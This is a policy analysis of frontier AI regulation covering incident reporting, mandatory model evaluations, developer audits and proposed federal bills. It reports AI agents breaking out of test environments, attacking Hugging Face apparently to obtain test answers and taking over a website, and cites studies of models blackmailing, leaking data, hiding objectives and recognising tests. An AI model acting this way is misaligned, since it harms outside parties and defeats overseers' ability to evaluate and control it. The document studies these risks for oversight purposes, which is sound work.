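This objection is much stronger against CIRCIA than against a frontier AI law. If five large developers each had 80 loss-of-control incidents a year, the state would receive 400 reports a year, or about eight a week, and a small team of specialists could read them all. The figure of 80 is a rough guide taken from California's complaint. It may cover a period longer or shorter than a year, and other developers may have more or fewer incidents. If the true number were ten times higher, the state would need to sort the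 reports, but a government should know if incidents are that frequent.

A narrow trigger saves officials time but deprives them of most of the warning. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents in May, two months before the attack. Each episode before July may not have looked serious on its own, but a regulator who received lists of such episodes from OpenAI and other developers might have seen that containment was failing across the industry and asked what companies were doing about it. Under SB 53's definition, officials would hear about the problem only once it had become a disaster or a developer had judged its own model's deception dangerous enough to report.

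Legislators could avoid much of the conflict by setting two deadlines. Developers would have 72 hours to report any case in which a model enters an outsider's systems without permission, whatever the damage. Every three months, they would submit a list of less serious losses of control and cases of models tampering with monitoring. Large developers in California already send the state's emergency office a summary of internal risks on roughly that schedule, so they could include the list with it. An engineer can establish from logs whether a model did any of these things, without having to estimate catastrophic risk under time pressure.

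Even if incidents are well defined, someone must be able to use the reports. Ziosi and co-authors list the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The state would need to decide which reports call for an immediate phone call and have people who understand the reports well enough to make that call.

### Incidents nobody reports

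A regulator usually can't tell when a developer has failed to report an incident. If a model escapes its test environment and does no visible damage, the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs, whereas a plane crash leaves wreckage. California requires companies to disclose data breaches, but a hacked company may not know that an AI model was responsible, let alone whose model it was.

The developer may not know about an incident either. Anthropic found its three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 test logs. Under any of the three state laws, its reporting deadline would not have started until it found them. A company that never searches its logs can therefore comply without effort, so OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring may be more useful than its new definition. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German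 website in May, which OpenAI had not previously disclosed.

Officials who don't receive an incident report have to ask for information. A group of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI after the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, but they knew to ask because OpenAI had announced what happened. CIRCIA lets CISA demand information from a company it believes has failed to report, and issue a subpoena if the company doesn't answer. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. Members of the public can report an incident through the office's portal, but the office doesn't have to read their reports.

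California's maximum fine of $1 million does little to make up for the low chance of detection. If a company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected cost of the fine would be $100,000, far less than the legal and commercial damage a candid report might cause. New York can seek more, up to $3 million, for a repeat violation. As with transparency reports, smaller frontier developers face no fine under either act's main penalty clause.

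OpenAI's experience may make other companies more cautious about disclosure. It announced the attack, let outsiders investigate parts of it and published a report, and then California sued it. The state's complaint is partly about what OpenAI allegedly left out, so disclosing less is not necessarily safer. Still, a developer's lawyers will notice that the company that published the most about its incidents became the first defendant. CIRCIA addresses this problem by limiting how regulators can use a company's own report against it, while leaving them free to act on evidence they obtain elsewhere. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but has no such limit, and the emergency office can pass them to other state agencies. If California added a similar limit, it would lose some easily obtained evidence but would probably receive more reports.

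## Mandatory evaluations of models

Evaluations give officials a chance to find a problem before something goes wrong, while incident reports reach them afterward. People use "mandatory testing" for four different duties. The quickest takes about three months, and the slowest has no foreseeable date.

| Duty | What has to exist first | Speed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Run some test | The company's own methods | In force, after 94 days of lead time in California and 415 in the EU |
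| Run a specified test | An agreed test and someone with authority to choose it | More than two years when standards committees do the work, judging by Europe's high-risk rules |
| Let the government test | A right of access and officials able to use it | The right can start at once, but building the staff takes years |
| Pass before release | A standard, a tester, an official who can refuse and a way to appeal | No US or EU law in force requires it of frontier models |

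California's law comes close to the lightest duty, because a large developer has to summarize its risk assessments but chooses the tests itself.

Requiring developers to run a specific test takes longer because someone has to specify the test first. Khan writes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), or even for evaluating hacking and weapons-related abilities. If Congress required a standard test for loss of control today, developers would have no such test to run.

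Governments already test models by agreement. Anthropic says it submits its systems before release to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A short statute would be enough to make this testing compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would do so. The European Commission has had a right of access to models since August 2026. Neither a bill nor a right of access provides people who know how to test a frontier model.

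Requiring models to pass an evaluation before release needs all of this and a pass mark. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and several federal proposals from 2026 would let officials refuse a release.

### What a behavioral test can establish

Most evaluations are behavioral, meaning the tester gives the model tasks or questions and looks at what it does. These evaluations are good at showing that a capability is present, because one success is enough. For example, if a model writes a working exploit for a software vulnerability, the tester knows it can write exploits.

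A model's failure at a task is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have held back. The problem is worst for hidden objectives, meaning goals that a model pursues but conceals. A model with a hidden objective may give exactly the same answers as a model without one, so testers can't tell them apart from the answers alone.

A clean result can still be informative. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a hidden objective. If testing would expose half of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 percent. If every such model would recognize the test and behave well, the chance stays at 10 percent. The value of the test therefore depends on how often it exposes models with hidden objectives, which nobody can measure without already knowing which models have them.

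### What laws presume and what verifiers can see

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments increasingly rely on behavioral tests as evidence for claims the tests can't support. They compiled 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary guidelines, the vetoed SB 1047 and companies' own safety frameworks. For each instrument, they compared the model access needed to produce the evidence it accepts with the access outside evaluators ordinarily get.

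The scale of evaluator access has five levels. Behavioral access only lets evaluators query the model and read its output. The next level adds documents, such as system cards. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access covers its full weights, training data and training process. The top level is verification by a state with legal power over the company, as in China. An instrument is rated green if evaluators already have the access they need, amber if special arrangements could provide it, and red if evaluators don't have that access at any useful scale.

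No instrument was fully green. Sixteen were amber, and three, including SB 53, were red. Singapore's AI Verify, a toolkit that mostly tests measurable properties such as bias and robustness, was part green and part amber. A UN resolution received no color.

A separate table by Seth and Sankarapu matches four types of claim with the evidence each needs. Behavioral tests are enough for limits on bias and robustness and for the presence of a capability, but the absence of deception or of hidden objectives requires evidence from inside the model. The table omits the claim that matters most for frontier laws, that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Elsewhere, Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioral tests for "narrow capability bounds" but not for "bounded catastrophic capability," and they don't define the boundary between the two. Whether behavioral tests suffice for a given bound probably depends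 on how hard the testers tried to get the best performance out of the model.

The color ratings deserve less confidence than the argument behind them. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the ratings depend partly on their own judgment and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal text. The AI Act's rules for the most capable models are rated amber and SB 53 is rated red, although both have the same access code. Seth and Sankarapu count four red rows in their discussion, but their table has three. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

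Seth and Sankarapu rate SB 53 as if it required developers to claim that a model has no hidden objectives and limited potential for loss of control. The statute requires a developer to describe its approach to such risks and summarize its assessments. A developer can do this honestly while admitting that it doesn't know whether the model has a hidden objective. The gap that Seth and Sankarapu find is real if officials or the public read a summary of tests that found no problems as proof of safety, but it is much smaller if they read the summary as a list of what the company tried.

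None of these errors affects the central argument, which follows from logic and not from the ratings. Because of them, however, the number of red and amber rows is weak evidence of which laws are hardest to verify.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can sometimes detect deception without relying on a model's answers, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers the model computes internally. In experiments by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, cited by Seth and Sankarapu, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones.

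Even with that error rate, most flagged responses would be honest if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one flagged response in eleven would be deceptive. That is accurate enough to help an investigator, but hardly enough to justify a regulator's refusal to allow a release.

In another experiment, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams competed to find a hidden objective in a model. Teams with access to the model's data and tools for inspecting its internals clearly outperformed one that had neither, so the contest doesn't show how much the tools alone contributed.

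Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to try these methods in a voluntary pilot, inside secure hardware that keeps the model's weights secret. They think the simpler parts could work today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but call the full version "aspirational" for models with 405 billion or more. Lawmakers could therefore quickly write a law requiring internal evidence of a frontier model's honesty, but developers could not yet comply with it.

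### The case for behavioral tests

Safety law can often require safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out a danger, without needing proof that the danger is absent. Anthropic voluntarily adopted safeguards on this basis in May 2025. Under such a rule, an inconclusive test leads to more protection instead of false assurance. This works well for weapons-related abilities, where a developer can add filters and restrict access. It works less well for hidden objectives, because no test could rule them out and the precautions would have to apply to every model.

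Defenders of behavioral testing also point to aviation and medicine, where regulators approve products based on tests that leave some uncertainty. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. These differences are a good reason to demand wider safety margins from AI developers, but not to discard the tests. Unlike a medicine, however, a model might behave better because it is being tested.

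There is some evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. In a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, which Seth and Sankarapu cite, models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and they distinguished test settings from real ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find the answers to a test, evidently recognized it as a test. This is weaker evidence of the problem that worries evaluators, because a hacking exercise is easy to recognize, while an evaluator looking for hidden objectives needs the model to mistake the test for ordinary work.

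Good mandates are harder to write because models may learn to recognize tests. A company must know which test it is required to run, but a published test can end up in a later model's training data. Legislators can avoid this by specifying the property to test and letting the evaluator keep changing the questions, but the evaluator must be skilled enough to keep writing new ones.

### The government evaluators

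The UK's AISI has the longer record. Seth and Sankarapu report that it evaluated more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025. It mostly had behavioral access, with deeper access to some models when the developer agreed. Because this access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can provide less next time.

CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and has no permanent basis in statute. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026, would give it one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Until Congress acts, a commerce secretary could shrink or repurpose the center, and a requirement that developers undergo its tests would depend on whether each administration was willing to run them.

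Khan estimates that the draft implies funding of about $100 million a year. CAISI would need computers cleared for classified work, though computing power isn't the main constraint, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. CAISI would also need experts whom AI companies can pay much more. OpenAI has proposed giving it the fast hiring powers that Congress created for the semiconductor program, but Khan points out that these don't close the pay gap. The government would also be hiring mostly from the companies it tests, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest.

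Better access could make each evaluator more productive. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would let federal evaluators request a developer's internal figures on the share of its research done by AI systems, including work that no human reviews. An evaluator could learn from company records in an afternoon what would otherwise take weeks of experiments to estimate. The evaluator would have to trust those records, but providing false records is riskier for a company than giving a vague answer.

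### The company proposals

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed the statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

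Khan describes the result as closer to a government testing team with a disclosure requirement than to a gate. This design is reasonable for most risks. A company that ignored a published warning would face angry customers and, if harm followed, a very strong case against it in court. The design also keeps one official from deciding what the public may use. But neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe, which is the kind of harm these evaluations mainly address.

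Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which proposed that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and bring in external evaluators. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. Khan adds that the government could also reverse such deployments. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

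Two days after the framework appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable and Mythos. The company's next proposal was much more cautious. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce would have to petition a federal court to stop a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Critics noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

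Hashim attributes the change to Anthropic's wish to protect itself from a capricious government, which is plausible given the timing. Anthropic said it would revise the draft's language on displacing state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some other objections. The June episode gives any developer a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, but a judge could review an order shortly after it took effect. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until the government won its case, so the procedure would be slowest in emergencies, when speed matters most.

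### The federal bills

The Great American AI Act gave most evaluation work to licensed private verifiers instead of the government (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Its federal testing program was voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The act would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the stated purpose, which was to let the federal government "establish testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks."

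Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill came seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a text that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

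There were three leading proposals by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the companies' proposals.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
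| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal, June 2026 | CAISI | None |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal, June 2026, followed by a narrower draft bill | Developers and external evaluators | Government could block or reverse; under the later draft, only a court could |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised by Trahan | Private verifiers | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards |
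| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December | Private verifiers | Yes; every advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, after an outline on 19 November | Government evaluators working inside companies | Yes; models must meet federal standards |

None of these is law, and the two bills that members have introduced will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Schiff's release, carried by Targeted News Service, came out on 3 December 2026, only a month before that deadline, so the MONITOR Act is best understood as a proposal for the next Congress.

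The timetables in the proposals look optimistic. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the act gave officials 180 days for each of three sets of rules, covering the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and the changes that would require a new assessment. The Commerce Department took much longer than that just to propose its far simpler 2024 reporting rule. Licensing private verifiers within 180 days would be remarkably fast, since the profession barely exists.

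The SAFE AI Act has a more realistic schedule. Most of its measures would begin 18 months after enactment, about the same lead time that Illinois gave developers to prepare for audits. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they would be about eleven times larger by the time the tests began. But a shorter delay would probably not produce qualified evaluators any sooner, so testing would start with fewer of them.

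The draft covers the wait by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says these would apply when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger." For the first year and a half, the secretary could stop a model under that general test, without detailed standards or a full evaluation service to support the decision. That is still better than the June order, which rested on an uncertain reading of export law.

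The SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test models before companies use them internally. OpenAI's blueprint requires its main evaluation only before public release, so the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack would not yet have needed one. The draft Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

More testing also brings danger, however, because the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all began in tests. A law that requires dangerous-capability tests will lead to more of them, some run by organizations with less experience than the leading developers. The law should set minimum containment rules from the first day, even if the standards for passing come later.

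### When the evaluator misses its deadline

Every pre-release testing law needs a rule for models that the evaluator hasn't reached in time. Suppose developers submit ten models a year, the evaluator can review six, and all six pass. The table shows what happens to the other four, and how the shortage grows if nothing changes.

| Rule for a missed deadline | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
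| Automatic permission | 4 models on the market without a review | 12 on the market without a review |
| Automatic extension, with no limit | 4 waiting; the next submission waits 8 months for its turn | 12 waiting; the next waits 2 years |
| Automatic refusal | 4 refused | 12 off the market, if developers keep resubmitting |

Automatic permission, the option OpenAI chose, reduces safety when there are too few evaluators. Khan observes that the requirement would constrain developers least when evaluation capacity was lowest. Automatic permission also gives developers a reason to submit many models at once, and it lets opponents of testing weaken the law by cutting funding instead of repealing it.

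Open-ended extension and automatic refusal keep the same number of models off the market. Refusal is harsher on the developer, who has to apply again without knowing when anyone will look at the model. Both rules give companies a strong reason to want a well-funded evaluator. They also let officials favor a company by moving its model up the queue, which is a serious concern after a year in which the government decided releases without published standards.

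How much delay to accept depends on how often a review would find a serious flaw. Suppose one model in ten has a catastrophic flaw that a review would catch. If the evaluator chooses its six models at random, automatic permission lets a flawed model through about once every two and a half years. The other two rules prevent that, but they hold back nine harmless models for every flawed one.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. If a flaw were certain to cause exactly $1 billion in damage, holding models back would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about $111 million per harmless model. A leading developer could lose more than that during a long delay. By the same calculation, delay is overwhelmingly worthwhile for a flaw that could help someone start a pandemic, so a single default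 for every missed deadline is hard to justify.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension. This helps when releases bunch together, because the evaluator can catch up during the quiet months that follow, but it helps much less with a permanent shortage. In a 90-day extension, an evaluator that completes six reviews a year would finish one more review and half of another, so three of the four waiting models would still be released without a completed review.

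The evaluator could instead screen all ten models briefly and fully review the six that look most dangerous. If the screening placed 80 percent of flawed models in that group, one flawed model would be released every five years under automatic permission, half as often as with random selection. The law could then set the default by risk, so that if the evaluator missed a deadline, models that had passed the screening would be released and the rest would be held. The screening would have to consider what each model can do rather than its version number, since a release labeled an update can be much more capable than its predecessor, as Google's update to Deep Think was.

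Congress could also fund the missing reviews with a fee on developers. Even if six reviews used CAISI's entire $100 million, ten would cost about $167 million. Split among five large developers, the extra $67 million comes to about $13 million a year each, less than 3 percent of revenue for a company just at the $500 million threshold in the state laws. The fee could raise that money within a year of enactment, but CAISI would still need time to hire and train staff.

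## Independent audits of developers

An evaluation examines a model, while an audit examines the company that built it. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that a safety officer will approve every release and that any model good at hacking will go only to vetted customers. If the company releases a harmless model before the officer approves it, the model will pass its evaluation but the company will fail its audit. If another model is good at hacking and the company restricts it as promised, the evaluator will report a dangerous capability and the auditor will report full compliance.

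An audit needs less new science than an evaluation, because auditors can often tell from emails, logs and meeting records whether a company kept a promise. Even so, Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to undergo audits, and the requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

### What Illinois requires

SB 315 requires developers above both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The text from the Illinois General Assembly limits the audit to one section of the act, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) instead describes the audit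 as a check on compliance with the whole act.

An auditor might still find an unreported incident, because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. But it is odd that Illinois doesn't require its own audits to cover incident reporting, because a developer can satisfy the act by complying with an equivalent federal regime only if that regime's audits do cover it.

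The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied," explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that some frameworks are too vague to audit because they contain promises that are almost impossible to break, such as "we may also solicit external expert input."

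The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. This is far more than outsiders get under California's law. But the developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Those restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding that the developer disputes. The act does not mention interviewing staff or testing the model, so auditors may have to negotiate for both.

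Under the act, a developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result of the audit. However, the developer chooses the auditor and can pick a different one the next year. The act leaves open whether an auditor that also sells the developer consulting services has a financial interest in it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly received on 11 May would have let officials read the report with only the redactions that federal law required. An amendment eight days later allowed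 the developer's usual redactions for trade secrets and security. The attorney general could presumably still subpoena the full report, but would need grounds to investigate, which might be in the redacted passages.

A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. A bad audit result carries no penalty of its own, though the attorney general could use it as evidence that the developer broke its framework. The act sets no penalties for careless auditors and no deadline for finishing audits. Because the Illinois framework requirement also begins on 1 January 2028, nobody could complete an audit of a full year's compliance before January 2029.

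### Why the duty starts in 2028

The first version of the bill to address AI, filed on 11 May, would have started audits on 1 January 2027 and required auditors only to follow "best practices." The Illinois General Assembly amendment of 19 May delayed the start by a year and required auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Rewind 93.5 reports that lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and role to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the bill. Lawmakers probably delayed the audits for similar reasons, since few firms could have met the new requirements within six months of the governor's signature.

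Trade groups wanted the duty removed altogether. In a letter to the governor, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026), NetChoice objected that the bill relied on "generally accepted auditing standards" that do not exist for frontier safety and provided no way to develop them. Three days later, the Computer & Communications Industry Association made the same objection in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (CCIA, 2026) and urged Illinois to follow Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether independent verification was feasible before requiring it.

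Auditors are in short supply. Latham & Watkins explains that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the companies.

Supporters reply that a mandate creates the market for audits. The NYU center expects the law to help auditing expertise and standards develop, and considers a year and a half long enough for such a modest audit. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to buy the audits, supported the bill, so they evidently don't think compliance is impossible, though their support is weaker evidence that the audits will be useful.

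The history of financial auditing partly supports the case for requiring AI audits before auditing standards exist. Congress began requiring independently certified accounts from companies selling securities to the public in 1933, but American accountants did not formally adopt generally accepted auditing standards until 1948. However, those accountants already belonged to an established profession and had been checking company books for decades.

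The trade groups are right that Illinois has required audits without arranging for anyone to write the standards. But a feasibility study would not produce standards either, or give anyone a reason to start an auditing firm. The NYU center proposes a simpler remedy, in which the emergency management agency would issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The agency could do that during 2027.

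### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

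- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is not a mandate because it creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They would also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance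 by the end of January.

The companies have 93 days from signing the Accord to hire an auditor, compared with 544 days under the Illinois act. But hiring an auditor takes only a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. They will also arrive a month before the minimum standards. That is reasonable if they spend January learning how the company works, but if they spend it helping to write the standards, they will later be checking their own work.

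The Accord could still make the Illinois duty easier to meet. If the companies complete real audits in 2027, the auditors will have some experience by the time the law applies. Levi and colleagues had already suggested that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. The Accord's audits almost certainly won't replace the Illinois ones, because the act accepts a federal document only if it requires equivalent audits, and the Accord is voluntary.

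None of the six companies appears to have publicly named its auditor by 6 December. The names in circulation are candidates for the Illinois work, and *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, by Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, mentions the four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and three research organizations (METR, Transluce and AVERI). EY, at least, seems interested in the field, since it published advice on the Accord for company boards in November (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*).

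### What an audit can establish without standards

Even without agreed standards, an auditor can check specific facts, such as whether the safety officer approved a release beforehand. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had ever done the loss-of-control assessments missing from its system cards. An auditor with access to the company's records could probably find out in a few days.

Questions of interpretation are harder to audit. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether its older framework required certain safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor could find out how OpenAI's staff understood the framework before the release, but would have no standard for deciding whose reading should prevail. The Illinois act doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material deviations", so one auditor might pass a company that another would fail. Readers would then learn little from comparing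 two developers' reports.

Auditing standards also determine how much evidence is enough. Auditors often examine a random sample of records, which works well for common failures. If one in ten internal approvals were missing, a sample of 30 would reveal the problem about 96 percent of the time.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding rare events. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 test logs. If each break-in had appeared in a single log, an auditor reading 1,000 logs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding any of them. The auditor would do better to test the company's own search, for example by planting a few fake incidents in the logs and checking whether the search finds them. Because the most important failures may be the rarest, an auditing standard for frontier developers would need to call for methods like this.

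### What limits on access do to findings

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the nonprofits also agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards were, how far the security failures extended, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

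The investigators learned a great deal about how the agents behaved, but most of the excluded questions were about OpenAI itself. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said the investigators did a good job but hardly dealt with the company's organizational failures. They had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their report is not evidence that those safeguards work.

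The period also began more than three weeks after the takeover of a German website in May, which Reuters later linked to OpenAI's agents. An investigation that started in May could have examined what OpenAI knew before the July attack and why it continued testing.

The investigators had little bargaining power, since OpenAI could have refused them access. A limited investigation was better than none, and they disclosed its limits so that readers could judge the findings fairly. But the result was closer to an evaluation of the agents than to an audit of the company.

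The Illinois act requires a detailed assessment of a developer's internal controls, so an auditor could not agree to ignore OpenAI's. The auditor must also describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, which should expose any large gap. However, the act doesn't specify the period an audit must cover or who decides which materials are reasonably necessary. A developer could still try to keep early warning signs from an auditor, who would risk losing a client by objecting.

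### Who should audit

Governments could rely on auditors that developers hire freely, private organizations that the government licenses, or government staff. The Great American AI Act draft would have used licensed organizations, which developers would have chosen and paid. The SAFE AI Act draft, which places government evaluators inside companies, is the closest model for audits by government staff.

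| Supplier | What has to exist first | Timing so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors hired by the developer | A willing auditor and a contract | 93 days under the Accord; 544 days in Illinois | The auditor needs to keep its client |
| Licensed verification organizations | A statute, licensing rules and successful applicants | The July FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days just to write the licensing rules | Developers still choose and pay, though the government can withdraw a license |
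| Government assessors | A statute, expert staff and secure handling of company secrets | Most SAFE AI Act measures would begin 18 months after enactment | Officials can misuse the access or stop the audits |

Khan argues that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The staffing numbers support this. If a thorough audit took six people four months, auditing five developers once a year would take the equivalent of ten full-time assessors, far fewer than the 36 people in the European Commission's evaluation unit. At $400,000 per assessor, including overheads, the audits would cost $4 million a year, or $800,000 per developer. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, because its act makes large developers pay for its administration.

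Auditors would be easier to hire than evaluators. Some would need to understand frontier models, but others could be experienced investigators or bank examiners, who already know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures.

Private auditors are also less independent because there are so few developers. If three firms shared five clients, each would have one or two, so a small firm that lost a client could lose half or all of its business in this field. A large accounting firm could easily survive the loss, but it might earn much more from selling the same client other services, and so still have a reason to keep the client happy.

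Licensing auditors looks like the least attractive option at this scale. Officials would need almost enough expertise to do the audits themselves, because they would have to write rules, examine applicants and supervise perhaps three firms that together audited five companies.

However, a government assessor would probably not start sooner than the auditors Illinois already requires. If the SAFE AI Act became law on 30 June 2027, most of its measures would take effect at the end of December 2028, almost a year after Illinois's audit requirement. Khan's argument is stronger for a legislature starting from nothing, which could hire ten assessors faster than it could establish a licensed profession.

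Government assessors would also be independent of developers but not of politicians. After the sudden order against Anthropic's models in June, companies have reason to worry about what officials might do with complete access to their records. A hostile administration could end government audits by reassigning ten people, whereas private auditors could continue as long as the law required companies to hire them.

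Illinois legislators could have the state assign a private auditor to each developer and collect the fee, which would give auditors less reason to please the companies they examine. They could also restore the provision in the text filed on 11 May that gave the state access to reports without the developer's own redactions. Both changes would take a short amendment and no additional experts, so they could be ready when the audits begin in January 2028.

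## Requirements on how models and chips are built

An auditor can only check whether a frontier developer built the safeguards it chose for itself. An architectural mandate takes some of that choice away.

A rule on how models or chips are built can prescribe a design, such as "every AI chip must contain a counter that records its operations." It can also prescribe a result and leave the method to the company, as in "a developer must be able to stop its model within an hour." A design is usually easier to inspect, because an inspector can look for the part. But prescribing one can tie an industry to technology that becomes outdated. Ansari notes that if cryptographers find a weakness in a method built into a chip's circuits, the owner has to replace the chip. A rule about results avoids this problem, but it works only if somebody can measure the result.

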